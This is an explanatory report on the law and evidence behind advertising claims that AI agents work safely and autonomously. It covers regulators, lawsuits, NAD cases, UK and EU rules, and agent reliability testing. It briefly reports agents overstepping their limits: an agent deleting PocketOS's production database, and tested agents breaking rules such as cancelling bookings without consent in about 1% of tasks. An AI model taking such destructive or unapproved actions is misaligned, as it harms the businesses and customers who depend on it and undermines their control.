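Her sincerity is therefore a good defence to the most serious charge but almost no defence against the FTC. Under the exception in the first row, an investor could argue that such a precise figure misled people about the company's evidence, even if the agent was as good as she said. The FTC reasons similarly about implied support, but in a fraud case under Section 10(b) the investor would still have to show that she intended to mislead people or was reckless about doing so.

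The intent requirement can also favour a company that never checks how much of the work people are doing. Much of the evidence against Presto and Saniger came from messages and updates that gave managers this information. A company without such records might have been harder to accuse of fraud, though the SEC could still have called it negligent. Quinn Emanuel advise companies to have a "reasonable basis", which is also the FTC's standard, for statements about AI before raising money. This advice is sensible for a vendor because customers and investors are likely to see the same figures.

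### Investor lawsuits and how often they survive

Shareholders can also sue together in a class action, typically after bad news cuts the share price. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts 7 AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. The AI-related suits from 2026 made up 13% of the main group of filings but 73% of the investor losses at issue.

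Few of these suits are likely to test whether a product works without people. Of the 15 filed in early 2026, seven concerned companies developing AI, five concerned data centres, and none involved self-driving vehicles. The consultancy CRA (2026), which also tracks these suits, notes that some include allegations unrelated to AI. The rise in filings shows that AI companies have become riskier to run or insure, but it is weak evidence that more of them are lying about automation.

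Sources disagree about how well the suits do. The first big test is the motion to dismiss, in which a company asks the judge to throw the case out before either side has to hand over evidence. An analysis in Law360 (2025) examined nine rulings on such motions in AI cases filed between January 2023 and June 2025, and found that the cases were no more likely than average to survive. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* says instead that courts dismiss AI suits less often and that more of them settle. Nobody can yet give a reliable survival rate for the recent suits, because nine rulings are too few and more than half of the suits filed since the start of 2024 date from 2025 or later. Across securities class actions of all kinds, the median dismissal in 2026 came 1.5 years after the first complaint and the median settlement 3.7 years after filing,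 according to Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026).

In July 2025 a New York federal judge dismissed a case against the automation software company UiPath over statements about its turnaround strategy. According to Mondaq's *Southern District of New York Dismisses Securities Fraud Claims*, the investors had not adequately alleged that some of the statements were false, that the company had the required state of mind, or that the statements had caused their losses.

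Courts have also disagreed with regulators about which claims are too vague to matter. One investor suit concerned Cruise, a robotaxi company whose car struck a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her down the street. The court treated plain phrases such as "fully driverless" much like puffery and dismissed the claims based on them as legally insufficient. But it allowed claims about "Level 4" autonomy to proceed. Level 4 is an engineering category for vehicles that drive themselves under defined conditions, and the court could not yet tell whether the cars met its criteria. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) observes that the two descriptions meant essentially the same thing.

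The Cruise ruling is odd, because more people understand "fully driverless" than "Level 4". California's DMV took the plain words "Full Self-Driving" much more seriously when it judged Tesla's marketing to drivers. The Cruise ruling suggests that investors suing an agent vendor would have more success challenging a defined measure, such as a 99.9% success rate, than the word "autonomous". Relying on the same distinction in advertising would be risky.

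A federal court let a suit proceed against a company in Connecticut over its AI health platform, even though the company's promise to "deliver improved and personalized health insights" sounded like ordinary marketing. Former employees alleged that the platform had never existed and that the company could not use data in the way it described, according to *Securities and Derivative Litigation*, a report by the law firm Dechert. Dechert sees an emerging strategy of recruiting former technical employees to help AI suits survive dismissal. The strategy makes sense because investors need specific facts before they can demand a company's documents, and former engineers are among the few outsiders who know how much of a product ran without people.

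## Who else can challenge a claim, and who must prove what?

The FTC can win a case by proving that a seller lacked adequate evidence for a claim, but most other challengers have to prove that the claim is false or misleading. Suppose a vendor advertises that its incident-response agent resolves 99.9% of incidents, and nobody has measured the rate. The FTC would probably win, while a rival or a customer who sued would probably lose for lack of evidence against the claim.

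The party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive, while the party with the burden of production must put forward some evidence at a given stage. A law can therefore leave the burden of proof on the challenger but still require the seller to produce evidence for its claim.

| Challenger | What decides the case | Who must show it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor in court, ordinary claim | Whether the claim is false or misleading | The competitor | Order to stop, sometimes damages or profits |
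| Competitor in court, "tests prove" claim | Whether the tests support the claim | The seller identifies the tests, and the competitor shows that they fall short | The same |
| Competitor at NAD, or NAD itself | Whether the seller has adequate support | The seller | Recommendation to change or drop the claim |
| State officials (California's rule) | Whether the claim is false or misleading | The state, which can first demand the seller's evidence | Order to stop, refunds, penalties |
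| Buyer suing over advertising (California's rule) | Whether the claim is false or misleading | The buyer | Order to stop, refunds |
| Business customer suing under its contract | Whether the product matched the promise | The customer | Damages, often capped |
| UK or EU authorities | Whether the claim is accurate | The seller, if the court or authority asks | Order to stop, sometimes fines |

### Competitors in court

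The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, also lets a company sue over a competitor's false advertising. The company has to prove that the claim is literally false, or that it misleads buyers even though its words are true. To prove that a true claim is misleading, courts usually expect a survey or other evidence of what buyers understood. Showing that the advertiser's evidence was weak is not enough. To stop the 99.9% claim, a rival would therefore need its own evidence that the agent succeeds less often.

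The rule changes when an advertisement says that tests prove the claim. The advertiser must then identify the tests, and the competitor can win by proving that they do not establish the claim. The best-known example is *Castrol, Inc. v. Quaker State Corp.* (1992), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

In November 1991 Quaker State began airing a television commercial for its motor oil. The company warned that up to half of all engine wear can happen when a car starts, and said "tests prove" that its oil protects better at that moment than any other leading oil of its grade. Castrol, which made one of those other oils, sued the following month.

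Quaker State relied on two sets of tests by Rohm and Haas, the company that made an additive in its oil. In 1987 Rohm and Haas compared the oil with a generic one. Quaker State's oil reached distant parts of the engine as much as 100 seconds sooner, but after 64 starts the two oils contained about the same amount of metal debris, which is a sign of wear. The testers suspected that oil left over from earlier runs was protecting the engine, so they burned it off between starts, but they still found no significant difference. In 1991 Rohm and Haas compared Quaker State's oil with four leading brands but did not measure wear. At 20 degrees below zero Fahrenheit, Quaker State's oil took 345 seconds to reach the engine parts, while the others took between 430 and 510.

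Quaker State's expert argued that oil which arrives faster must protect better. Castrol's experts replied that leftover oil protects the engine until even the slowest new oil arrives, so the speed makes no difference. The trial judge found the "tests prove" claim literally false without requiring Castrol to run its own engine test, and stopped the commercial while the case continued. The appeals court agreed.

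Quaker State measured speed but advertised protection. An agent vendor could easily make the same mistake, for example by timing how quickly its agent closes incidents and then advertising that tests prove its repairs are safe.

The claim "resolves 99.9% of production incidents" does not mention a test. A competitor could argue that such a precise figure implies one, but it would have to persuade the court of this before using the easier rule. A vendor can therefore make itself harder to sue by leaving its tests out of its advertising, even though buyers would benefit from knowing about them.

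Rival vendors are better equipped than most buyers to test an agent, since they may already have a set of staged incidents and engineers who can judge the repairs. But software contracts sometimes forbid competitors from using or benchmarking a product. A vendor may also hesitate to sue over a type of claim it makes itself.

Customers cannot sue under the Lanham Act. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court explained that the Act protects a company's commercial interest in its own sales and reputation. Even a business whose supplier misled it into buying an inferior product must therefore sue under another law.

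### NAD, where the advertiser has to produce support

A competitor that cannot prove a claim false can take it to NAD, where the advertiser has to show that it has support. A case usually proceeds as follows:

1. A competitor files a written challenge and pays a fee, or NAD opens an inquiry itself.
2. The advertiser responds with its evidence. It can show trade secrets to NAD without showing them to the competitor.
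3. NAD decides which messages the advertisement conveys and whether the evidence supports each of them. If it does not, NAD recommends that the advertiser change or drop the claim.
4. The advertiser states whether it will comply, or appeals to the National Advertising Review Board.
5. If the advertiser refuses to take part or to comply, NAD can refer the matter to the FTC or another government agency.

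NAD is the more promising forum for a rival that doubts the 99.9% figure. The rival would need to explain why the claim requires support, and the vendor would then have to produce its test records. If the vendor had none, it would lose. But the rival could not win money, and NAD cannot force a company to hand over documents or testify under oath.

NAD closed 143 cases in 2025, including 24 about compliance with earlier decisions, according to the *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) from BBB National Programs, the non-profit organisation that runs NAD. The advertiser had support for everything at issue in only six cases. In another 58, NAD said the advertiser should change or drop claims, and 28 had mixed results. The figures are a poor guide to advertising in general, because competitors have every reason to challenge the weakest claims they can find. But they suggest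 that an advertiser whose claims NAD reviews should expect to change something.

NAD opens about a fifth of its cases itself. It looks, among other things, for new kinds of claims and for claims that consumers cannot evaluate, and claims about AI agents fit both descriptions. Four of the cases from its own monitoring in 2025 concerned AI. In one of them, the advertiser had made an objective claim about productivity, but its study showed only that people felt more productive. A vendor that advertises "hours saved" on the basis of a customer survey would have the same problem.

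AI cases have continued in 2026 but are still few. In *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims*, Mon (2026) counted the inquiry into Kami Vision as the fourth in 12 months. The company sold a home camera that used AI to detect falls. It advertised that the camera "ensures 99% accuracy, meaning no more false alerts", and elsewhere put the accuracy at 99.5%. A camera that is 99% accurate can still send false alerts. If it checked for falls once a minute and was wrong 1% of the time, it would make about 14 mistakes a day.

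When NAD wrote to Kami Vision, the company said that it no longer marketed the system and had permanently dropped the claims, so NAD did not analyse them. The advertising ended quickly and cheaply, but buyers did not learn whether the company had ever tested the camera.

NAD's decisions have no legal force. According to a footnote in an article from the law firm Olshan, the FTC wrote in a 1994 case that the decisions of such organisations "are not controlling" in its own proceedings, although it often agrees with them. A referral or an unfavourable decision can still lead to government action, sometimes years later. NAD found in 1995 that several claims for the dietary supplement Cholestaway lacked support, and the FTC announced a settlement with its maker in 1998.

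Buyers who sue cannot rely on an NAD decision to prove their case either. In 2013 a federal court in New Jersey considered a suit against Bayer after NAD had found the company's supporting study unreliable. The court held that NAD's decision was not enough to support even an allegation that the advertising was false, according to Bloomberg Law's *Consumer Fraud Class Actions* (2013). This is logical, because a product may work even if the study behind it is unreliable, but it means that a buyer needs new evidence.

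### State attorneys general

States have their own consumer protection laws, and Texas has used its law in a case that closely resembles one about an agent's success rate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces advertised separate rates for "critical" and "severe" hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact), each below one in 100,000.

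In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced that an investigation had found these figures "likely inaccurate". He said they might have deceived hospitals about how accurate and safe the product was. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its error rate.

Texas and Pieces settled with an assurance of voluntary compliance, which is a company's promise about its future conduct. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes, but Pieces paid nothing. Its advertising must now clearly define the metrics it uses, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, and Pieces must explain how it calculates them. Alternatively, Pieces can have an outside auditor substantiate the claims, according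 to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that Texas could end it after one year on request.

The definitions matter because almost any AI product could report a very low rate of "severe" errors if its maker defined "severe" narrowly enough. A hospital needs to know whether a wrong dose counts as severe, who looked for errors and how many notes they read. Someone buying an incident-response agent has the same questions about "safely", since the vendor might count only deleted data as harm and ignore a repair that slowed the whole service for an hour. Disclosing a definition doesn't show that the figure is right, but it gives a buyer something specific to challenge. An auditor's report would be stronger evidence if the auditor chose the cases and saw all the results.

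Texas settled without having to prove anything in court. A state that does go to court may face a heavier burden than the FTC. In California, the attorney general, local prosecutors and some other officials can write to an advertiser and demand the facts behind a claim. If the answer is inadequate, they can publicly explain why the claim is misleading or sue to stop it. But if they sue, they still have to prove that the claim is false or misleading, as the California Court of Appeal explained in *National Council Against Health Fraud, Inc. v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2003). The power to demand facts covers claims "made to consumers in California", so it is doubtful that officials could use it against a vendor that advertises only to large companies.

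States have also begun to challenge AI developers' statements about testing. In October 2026, at least eight states sued OpenAI separately, alleging among many other things that it had misled people into thinking ChatGPT underwent adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them.

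### Buyers who sue over advertising

The King Bio case was mainly about whether private parties should have the same power as California's officials. King Bio sold homeopathic remedies, which contain tiny amounts of their ingredients, for problems such as stress, colds, snoring and tobacco cravings. A campaign group, the National Council Against Health Fraud, sued over the advertising of 50 of these products. It argued that the claims had no scientific basis and that King Bio should have to prove them.

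The group had not tested any of the remedies. Its expert testified that homeopathy in general does not work, but the group presented no evidence about King Bio's own products. The trial judge ruled for King Bio as soon as the group finished presenting its case, and the California Court of Appeal agreed.

The court reasoned that California's legislature had given the power to demand evidence to a limited number of officials, which protected advertisers from harassment by an unlimited number of private parties. It added that officials who publicise what they learn must take care to protect trade secrets, but private parties have no such duty. The court also saw nothing that made the group's task especially difficult, since anyone could buy and test the remedies.

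This last reason is much weaker for AI agents, because a buyer can arrange a trial of a snoring remedy far more easily than it can test for an agent's rare failures. King Bio could also point to federal rules that recognised homeopathic remedies, which the court treated as a further reason not to shift the burden. Incident-response agents have no equivalent rules. But the court relied mainly on the legislature's choice, so these differences probably wouldn't be enough to shift the burden without a new law.

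The court compared this with federal law, under which the FTC also carries the burden of proof. But a private party in California cannot meet that burden by showing only that the seller had no reasonable basis for the claim.

Courts still follow the decision. Syfert's *National Council Against Health Fraud, Inc. v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, a page that tracks later citations, lists 2025 federal rulings in California that cite it. LexBlog's *Long Live the King Bio* (2017) reports that other states also let only their officials demand evidence.

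Buyers have two partial ways around the rule. If they allege enough facts to avoid dismissal, they can usually demand the vendor's relevant internal documents before trial, including test results. They may also be able to show that an advertisement saying "tests prove" is false, because it makes a factual claim about the tests themselves. The King Bio court did not decide whether a seller should have to disclose its tests in such a case, because the group had conceded that none of King Bio's advertisements made that kind of claim.

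### Business customers and their contracts

A company whose agent has damaged its systems would more often rely on its contract with the vendor. In the United States it has two main arguments.

The first is that the vendor broke an express warranty, a factual promise about a product that forms part of the bargain. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for the sale of goods, a seller can give a warranty without using the word or intending to give one. A factual claim in an advertisement can be enough, though mere praise is not. Courts disagree about whether online software counts as goods, but general contract law also enforces factual promises. The customer has to prove only that the agent did not perform as promised, not that the vendor was dishonest or careless.

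A success rate is hard to enforce in this way. Suppose the vendor promised 99.9% and the agent deletes a database during the customer's 200th incident. An agent that succeeded 99.9% of the time would still have about an 18% chance of failing at least once in 200 incidents, so this failure hardly proves that the figure was wrong. The customer would do better to rely on the word "safely". Better still, it could ask for a contract term saying that the agent will never delete data without an engineer's approval, because a single unapproved deletion would prove a breach.

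The customer's other argument is misrepresentation, meaning that a false statement of fact persuaded it to sign. To prove fraud, it usually has to show that the vendor knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and that the customer reasonably relied on it. Advertising 99.9% without measuring anything may well count as not caring, but the customer must still prove that the statement was false.

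Many software contracts contain clauses that weaken both arguments:

- An entire-agreement clause says that the written contract replaces all earlier statements, which may include the advertisement and anything the sales team said.
- In a non-reliance clause, the customer declares that it did not rely on such statements. Some states let a clear clause of this kind defeat even a fraud claim between experienced businesses, while others are more reluctant.
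- A disclaimer says that the vendor provides the software "as is" and gives no warranties beyond those in the contract.
- A cap limits damages, often to the fees that the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A related clause typically excludes lost profits and other indirect losses.

The last of these can matter most. A customer that pays $2,000 a month might recover no more than $24,000, even if it lost a large contract because of an outage. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, much of the harm came from missing bookings and days of repair work. Clauses of this kind are written to exclude or limit such losses. Courts generally enforce them between businesses, though many will not let a vendor use one to escape liability for its own fraud.

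Vendors have a fair argument for these limits. A company that charges $2,000 a month cannot insure every customer against losing its whole business, and a customer can pay more for better terms or buy insurance elsewhere. But a vendor that advertises 99.9% and disclaims every warranty leaves the customer with nearly all the risk that the figure is wrong. A careful buyer will therefore ask for the contract to state the advertised rate and define success. A refusal is some evidence of how much the vendor trusts the figure.

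### The United Kingdom

English law is more favourable to a misled customer because it puts part of the burden of proof on the seller. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the customer must first show that a false statement led it to sign a contract. The seller must then pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement, and did believe it, until the contract was made. This test resembles the FTC's requirement of a reasonable basis, but it applies only once the customer has proved the statement false. A clause that excludes liability for misrepresentation is valid only if it is reasonable.

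Most agent vendors advertise to businesses, and the UK has separate rules for that advertising. The Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 prohibit advertising that is likely to deceive business buyers and affect their decisions, or to injure a competitor. They specifically mention the results a buyer can expect from a product and the results of tests on it. Local trading standards offices and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can ask a court to stop a misleading advertisement.

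The court can then require the advertiser to provide evidence that a factual claim is accurate. If the evidence is missing or inadequate, the court may treat the claim as inaccurate. An authority could therefore stop an unsupported 99.9% claim without testing the agent. It also would not have to show that anyone had lost money or that the advertiser had been careless. The court may also order the advertiser to publish a correction.

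Misleading business advertising can also be a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. An advertiser has a defence if it relied on information from someone else and took all reasonable precautions. A vendor that repeated an AI developer's benchmark figure might try this defence, but it would be hard to establish if the vendor had never checked whether the figure applied to its own product.

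The CMA has had a similar power over advertising to consumers since April 2025, under the *Enforcement of consumer protection law* part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The CMA first gives a company provisional notice that it appears to have broken the law. If the company contests this, the CMA can demand evidence for the company's factual claims and decide that an unsupported claim is inaccurate, without going to court first.

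Both powers begin with a suspected violation, and both concern whether a claim is accurate. A company might therefore be able to defend itself with tests it ran after the advertisement appeared, which the FTC's rule would not allow. The UK's advertising code, by contrast, requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publication, as CTPA's *ASA Ruling on Misleading Clinically Proven Claim* (2026) explains. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry's self-regulatory body, applies the code. In April 2026 it ruled against an advertisement that said a skin serum was "clinically proven" to reduce dark patches in two weeks, although the claim was based on a 10-week clinical study.

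The ASA does not appear to have ruled on an AI agent yet. In its advice on AI assistants, *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, it tells advertisers to hold evidence for any objective claim about what a product can do. Its example is an app that calculates the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph. The ASA could find the advertisement misleading if the advertiser had no evidence that the app was accurate. But it may treat vague promises of "productivity" as puffery.

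In March 2026 the CMA published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance for businesses that use agents to deal with consumers, for example to answer questions or process refunds. It says a business is responsible for what its agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. It also tells businesses not to overstate what AI can do. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but breaking the underlying law can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

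The guidance tells businesses to "make sure there is a human in the loop" who actively checks the agent's decisions, which is awkward for anyone who advertises "no human in the loop". A British retailer that bought a customer service agent to avoid employing such a person might find that it still needed one. The guidance also warns that a business may break the law if it does not check that its supplier has trained the agent properly, so the retailer has a reason to demand the vendor's test results.

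### The European Union

EU law requires member states to give their courts or authorities the same kind of power. For advertising to consumers, *Courts and administrative authorities*, an article of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, requires that they be able to demand evidence for a factual claim where that seems appropriate, and to treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is insufficient. A separate directive provides for a similar power over misleading advertising to businesses. Under its preamble, countries need not vet advertising in advance, and national law governs the burden of proof, so the same advertisement for an agent could be easier to challenge in one member state than in another.

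The EU's AI Act goes further for some products. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems must declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, whether or not they advertise those figures. Buyers would receive the figures without having to sue or complain. They could also spot an exaggerated advertisement if the instructions gave a lower success rate.

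This duty does not apply yet because the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

Most incident-response agents will probably fall outside the duty even then. The Act's list includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which might cover an agent that protects a major internet exchange from failure. The list is unlikely to cover an agent that restarts an online shop's payment service, even if the shop depends on it.

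## What kind of test would support a claim that an agent is safe or autonomous?

No court or agency appears to have ruled on how much evidence a vendor needs before it calls an AI agent safe or autonomous. The nearest guide in US law is the FTC's six Pfizer factors. Most of them support requiring strong evidence for the invented advertisement, "Our agent resolves 99.9% of production incidents safely, with no human in the loop."

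### The six factors, one by one

The first factor is the type of claim. The advertisement gives a precise figure and promises safety, and the FTC has generally wanted tests for both kinds of claim. It also matters that buyers cannot easily check the claim. When Firestone advertised how well its tyres braked, the FTC objected that drivers lacked the equipment and knowledge to check this and had to rely on the maker.

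The next factor is the product. A vendor could fairly describe an incident-response agent that only reads logs and suggests causes as ordinary business software, unlike a drug. But to repair live systems without help, as advertised, an agent needs permission to restart services, change settings and perhaps delete data.

If the claim is false, the buyer can lose data and suffer long outages, which also hurt the buyer's own customers. Unusually, the claim itself can make the harm worse, because a buyer who believes "no human in the loop" may stop paying the engineer who would have caught the mistake. The buyer may also be liable for the damage. In an October 2026 opinion piece, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan writes that liability under consumer protection law extends to what a company's autonomous agents do.

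If the claim is true, the agent would shorten outages and cover nights for small companies that can't afford a night shift. These large benefits are a good reason not to demand, say, five years of operation without a failure as proof.

The cost of testing reduces what the law requires of vendors less than they might hope. Building a realistic test system and paying engineers to judge the repairs would be expensive, but repeating a test afterwards takes mostly computing time. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a team of six at Princeton University tested agents built on 15 models, using grants and some donated computing credits. A vendor that sells to large companies could presumably afford to test one product. The cost rises steeply with the advertised figure because rarer failures take more trials to find, but the vendor chose to advertise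 99.9% and could have chosen a lower figure.

The last factor is the amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable. Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards* calls it the most important factor, and for agents it is the least settled. Researchers at Princeton University told the US standards agency NIST that benchmark evaluations still focus "almost exclusively" on accuracy. Experts agree more on what is too little evidence than on what is enough. In *New Paper*, a blog post about their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare running a benchmark once to testing a car once in perfect weather.

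Without a settled standard, the FTC would probably use general wording. Its order against a face recognition company, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, requires "competent and reliable testing", which it defines in much the same way as the agency's older orders. IntelliVision must also record where its test images came from, how many it used, how it altered them, and anything that contradicts the results.

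The factors seem to require controlled tests of the agent as sold, on a realistic range of incidents, in which qualified people measure what the agent repairs, what it damages and how much human help it needs. A benchmark score or a page of customer stories would not be enough. The FTC would probably not insist on an outside tester, since it declined to require one for Workado. A more modest claim, such as that the agent "helps engineers find the cause of an incident", might need only a small trial in which some engineers use the agent and others don't.

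The factors may not settle what evidence a vendor needs, because the FTC uses them when it has no other evidence of what buyers expect. It accepts consumer surveys and expert testimony on that point. If a survey found that most software managers take "99.9%" to be based on a count of real incidents on live systems, the vendor might need that count, however good its simulations were.

### Firestone's ten good runs

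A well-conducted test can fail to support an advertisement if it measures something narrower than the claim. The ruling that upheld the ban on "The Safe Tire" also covered a second Firestone campaign, which ran in national magazines from January 1967 to September 1968. Firestone said its Wide Oval tyre, nearly two inches wider than regular tyres, would "stop 25% quicker".

Firestone had tested the Wide Oval tyre's stopping distance on a single day in May 1966. It made ten stops with the Wide Oval and ten with a narrower Firestone tyre, all from 15 miles per hour on the same wet, smooth concrete. The Wide Oval stopped in 53.2 feet on average, 29.8% less than the narrower tyre's 75.8 feet. Even the Wide Oval's longest stop, at 55 feet, was shorter than the narrower tyre's shortest, at 70 feet.

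The FTC objected that Firestone had used one set of runs on one surface to make a claim about all roads, all weather and all regular tyres. It didn't criticise the accuracy of the test. The Sixth Circuit said it would be tempted to add that Firestone had tested at only one speed.

Firestone reasonably argued that wet concrete is a typical hazard, and the FTC's own expert, Dr Brenner, seemed to accept that a tyre with this advantage on a wet surface would do better still on a dry one. But he would not accept that any single surface could represent driving across the country. In his own work on a traction standard, he had used five surfaces, about 65 sets of tyres and two manoeuvres (a straight stop and a spin-out on a curve). The court was "by no means sure" that the claim was false, but it ruled against Firestone because the company's data did not cover what it had claimed.

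Another hundred stops on the same concrete would not have helped, because Firestone already knew precisely how the two tyres behaved there. An agent vendor can easily make the same mistake by having its agent restart the same crashed service 10,000 times. That would give an extremely precise success rate for restarting the service, but almost no evidence of how the agent would handle a corrupted database.

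### Why 143,000 falls did not prove the claim

SafelyYou had far more data than Firestone. It sells an AI system that watches for falls in assisted living and memory care communities. When NAD opened an inquiry into its advertising, the company submitted an analysis of over 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities over five years, along with peer-reviewed publications, case studies, economic models and satisfaction surveys, according to the law firm Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*. NAD closed the case in August 2026 with mixed results, which BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026) sets out claim by claim:

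| Claim | NAD's conclusion |
|---|---|
| "On-site staff is alerted within seconds" | Supported |
| "Only one false alarm per sensor every two years" | Supported |
| 40% fewer falls and 80% fewer fall-related emergency visits "in the senior living communities we serve" | Supported |
| "Falls are detected with over 99% accuracy" | Supported, but SafelyYou should disclose that the figure comes from a single study |
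| "Proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs while elevating care" | Not supported without qualification |
| "Industry-leading capabilities and reliability" | Not supported, because SafelyYou had no reliable comparison with rivals |

The "proven" claim failed because the data showed only that communities using the system had better outcomes. Kelley Drye's *NAD Reminds AI Advertisers* explains that caregivers had used the system's information to change how they looked after residents, and the studies didn't separate the AI's effect from that of those changes. SafelyYou wrote in its own report that it could make "no causal attribution".

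The 40% claim that NAD accepted also contained the words "proven to reduce". Kilpatrick explains that SafelyYou had limited that claim to communities using the product. This only partly explains the decision, because caregivers in those communities also acted on the information. Perhaps NAD read the narrower claim as a report of what had happened and the broader one as a promise about what the technology does. A vendor would be unwise to assume that NAD will accept the word "proven" again.

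The people who work with an agent are very relevant to claims that it is autonomous. Suppose a vendor's customers have 40% less downtime after engineers start reading its agent's diagnoses. The vendor can advertise that result, but it has not shown that the agent would do as well without the engineers.

### Testing the product that customers get

In March 2026 NAD published a decision about another baby product, and this time it found all the advertiser's main claims supported. Dorel sells bassinets with CryAssist, a feature that uses AI to tell parents that a crying baby "might be sleepy, fussy, gassy, agitated, or hungry". BBB National Programs' *Advertising Watchdogs Find Dorel’s AI-Related Claims Supported* (2026) reports that Dorel submitted peer-reviewed research on the underlying model, which a Swiss company had developed, and evidence of how the technology performed in the bassinets.

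In the Dorel case, NAD said it considers the data used to train the model, the model's performance on new data, and "verification that the specific AI model performs in the product ..." (quoted in Mon, 2026, *NAD Decision Provides Guidance on Substantiating AI Claims*). Dorel's model distinguished types of cry with about 92% accuracy, and Dorel could show that it was as accurate inside the bassinet. Dorel's wording also helped, because a product that says a baby "might" be hungry can be wrong 8% of the time without making the advertisement false.

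Many agent vendors take a model from an AI developer and add their own instructions, software tools and permissions. The developer's published scores describe the model in the developer's set-up, so they support the vendor's claims roughly as much as the Swiss research supported Dorel's. The vendor still has to test the finished agent, though it may be tempted to skip this step. It probably can't inspect the developer's training data to see whether the model has already seen the test incidents, but it can write new ones, which the model is unlikely to have seen.

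### What "reliable" can mean for an agent

"Resolves 99.9%" is a success rate, and two agents with the same success rate can behave differently. One might always fail at the same three kinds of incident, which engineers could learn to handle themselves, while another might fail at random. Rabanser and colleagues drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people to divide reliability into four dimensions.

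**Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats the same task under the same conditions. The main score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so a vendor can't use this score alone as evidence that its agent works.

**Robustness** is how well the agent maintains its performance when conditions change. The researchers divided the success rate under changed conditions by the normal rate, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. They introduced faults in the tools, changed the data formats, and reworded the requests.

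**Predictability** is whether the agent can identify when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and compared the rating with the result. An agent that reports 90% confidence every time but succeeds at 70% of tasks is overconfident, and because its rating never changes, it doesn't help anyone choose which tasks to check.

The study defines **safety** narrowly as how often the agent breaks a rule, such as one against cancelling a booking without the customer's consent, and how much harm results. The researchers left this score out of their overall average because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time could still have an excellent average.

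Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tests used 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as finding facts online and reading spreadsheets, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds for a simulated customer. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also had each request reworded in five ways and made a fifth of the agent's tool calls fail.

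Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports success rates from 17% to 80%. Overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 and has improved much less over the two years than success rates. Most agents recovered well from faulty tools, but several did noticeably worse when someone rephrased the same request, and the lowest score for rewording was 0.76. A vendor that writes its own test incidents in tidy English may therefore get better results than customers whose alerts and instructions are full of abbreviations.

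The safety results conflict most with the invented advertisement. The agent with the best record broke a rule in about 1% of tasks, while the advertisement allows for anything to go wrong in only 0.1% of incidents. This comparison is rough, because breaking a rule doesn't always do harm and the AI model the study used to spot violations can make mistakes. Neither benchmark involves repairing a live system. Vendors may also have better agents than the study's fairly simple ones, and newer models.

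A high success rate doesn't remove the need to test an agent's robustness and safety separately, because the rate holds only for the conditions in which someone measured it, and safety depends on how bad the remaining failures are. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that succeeded 100% of the time would need no separate measure of reliability, because it would automatically be consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from that. At a true 99.9%, there would still be a fairly strong case for not measuring consistency separately.

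A predictable agent recognises when a task is beyond its ability, which is useful mainly because it can then stop and call an engineer. If the vendor has promised "no human in the loop", the agent has no engineer to call and can only stop, leaving the incident unresolved, or carry on despite the risk.

### A test for the invented advertisement

The vendor would have to start with a list of the incidents its customers actually have. It could then draw test cases from that list in realistic proportions, including ones it expects the agent to fail. Any incident the agent declines to handle must stay in the total.

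The vendor should also give the agent the permissions it would have at a customer's company. A test with read-only access is weak evidence of safety if customers will give the agent write access. The vendor should run the test on a disposable copy of a customer's system and include hazards found in real systems, such as a forgotten access token, a live database with a name like "test2", or backups that are deleted along with the original. PocketOS lost its data to a combination of this kind, which vendors can now reproduce in their tests.

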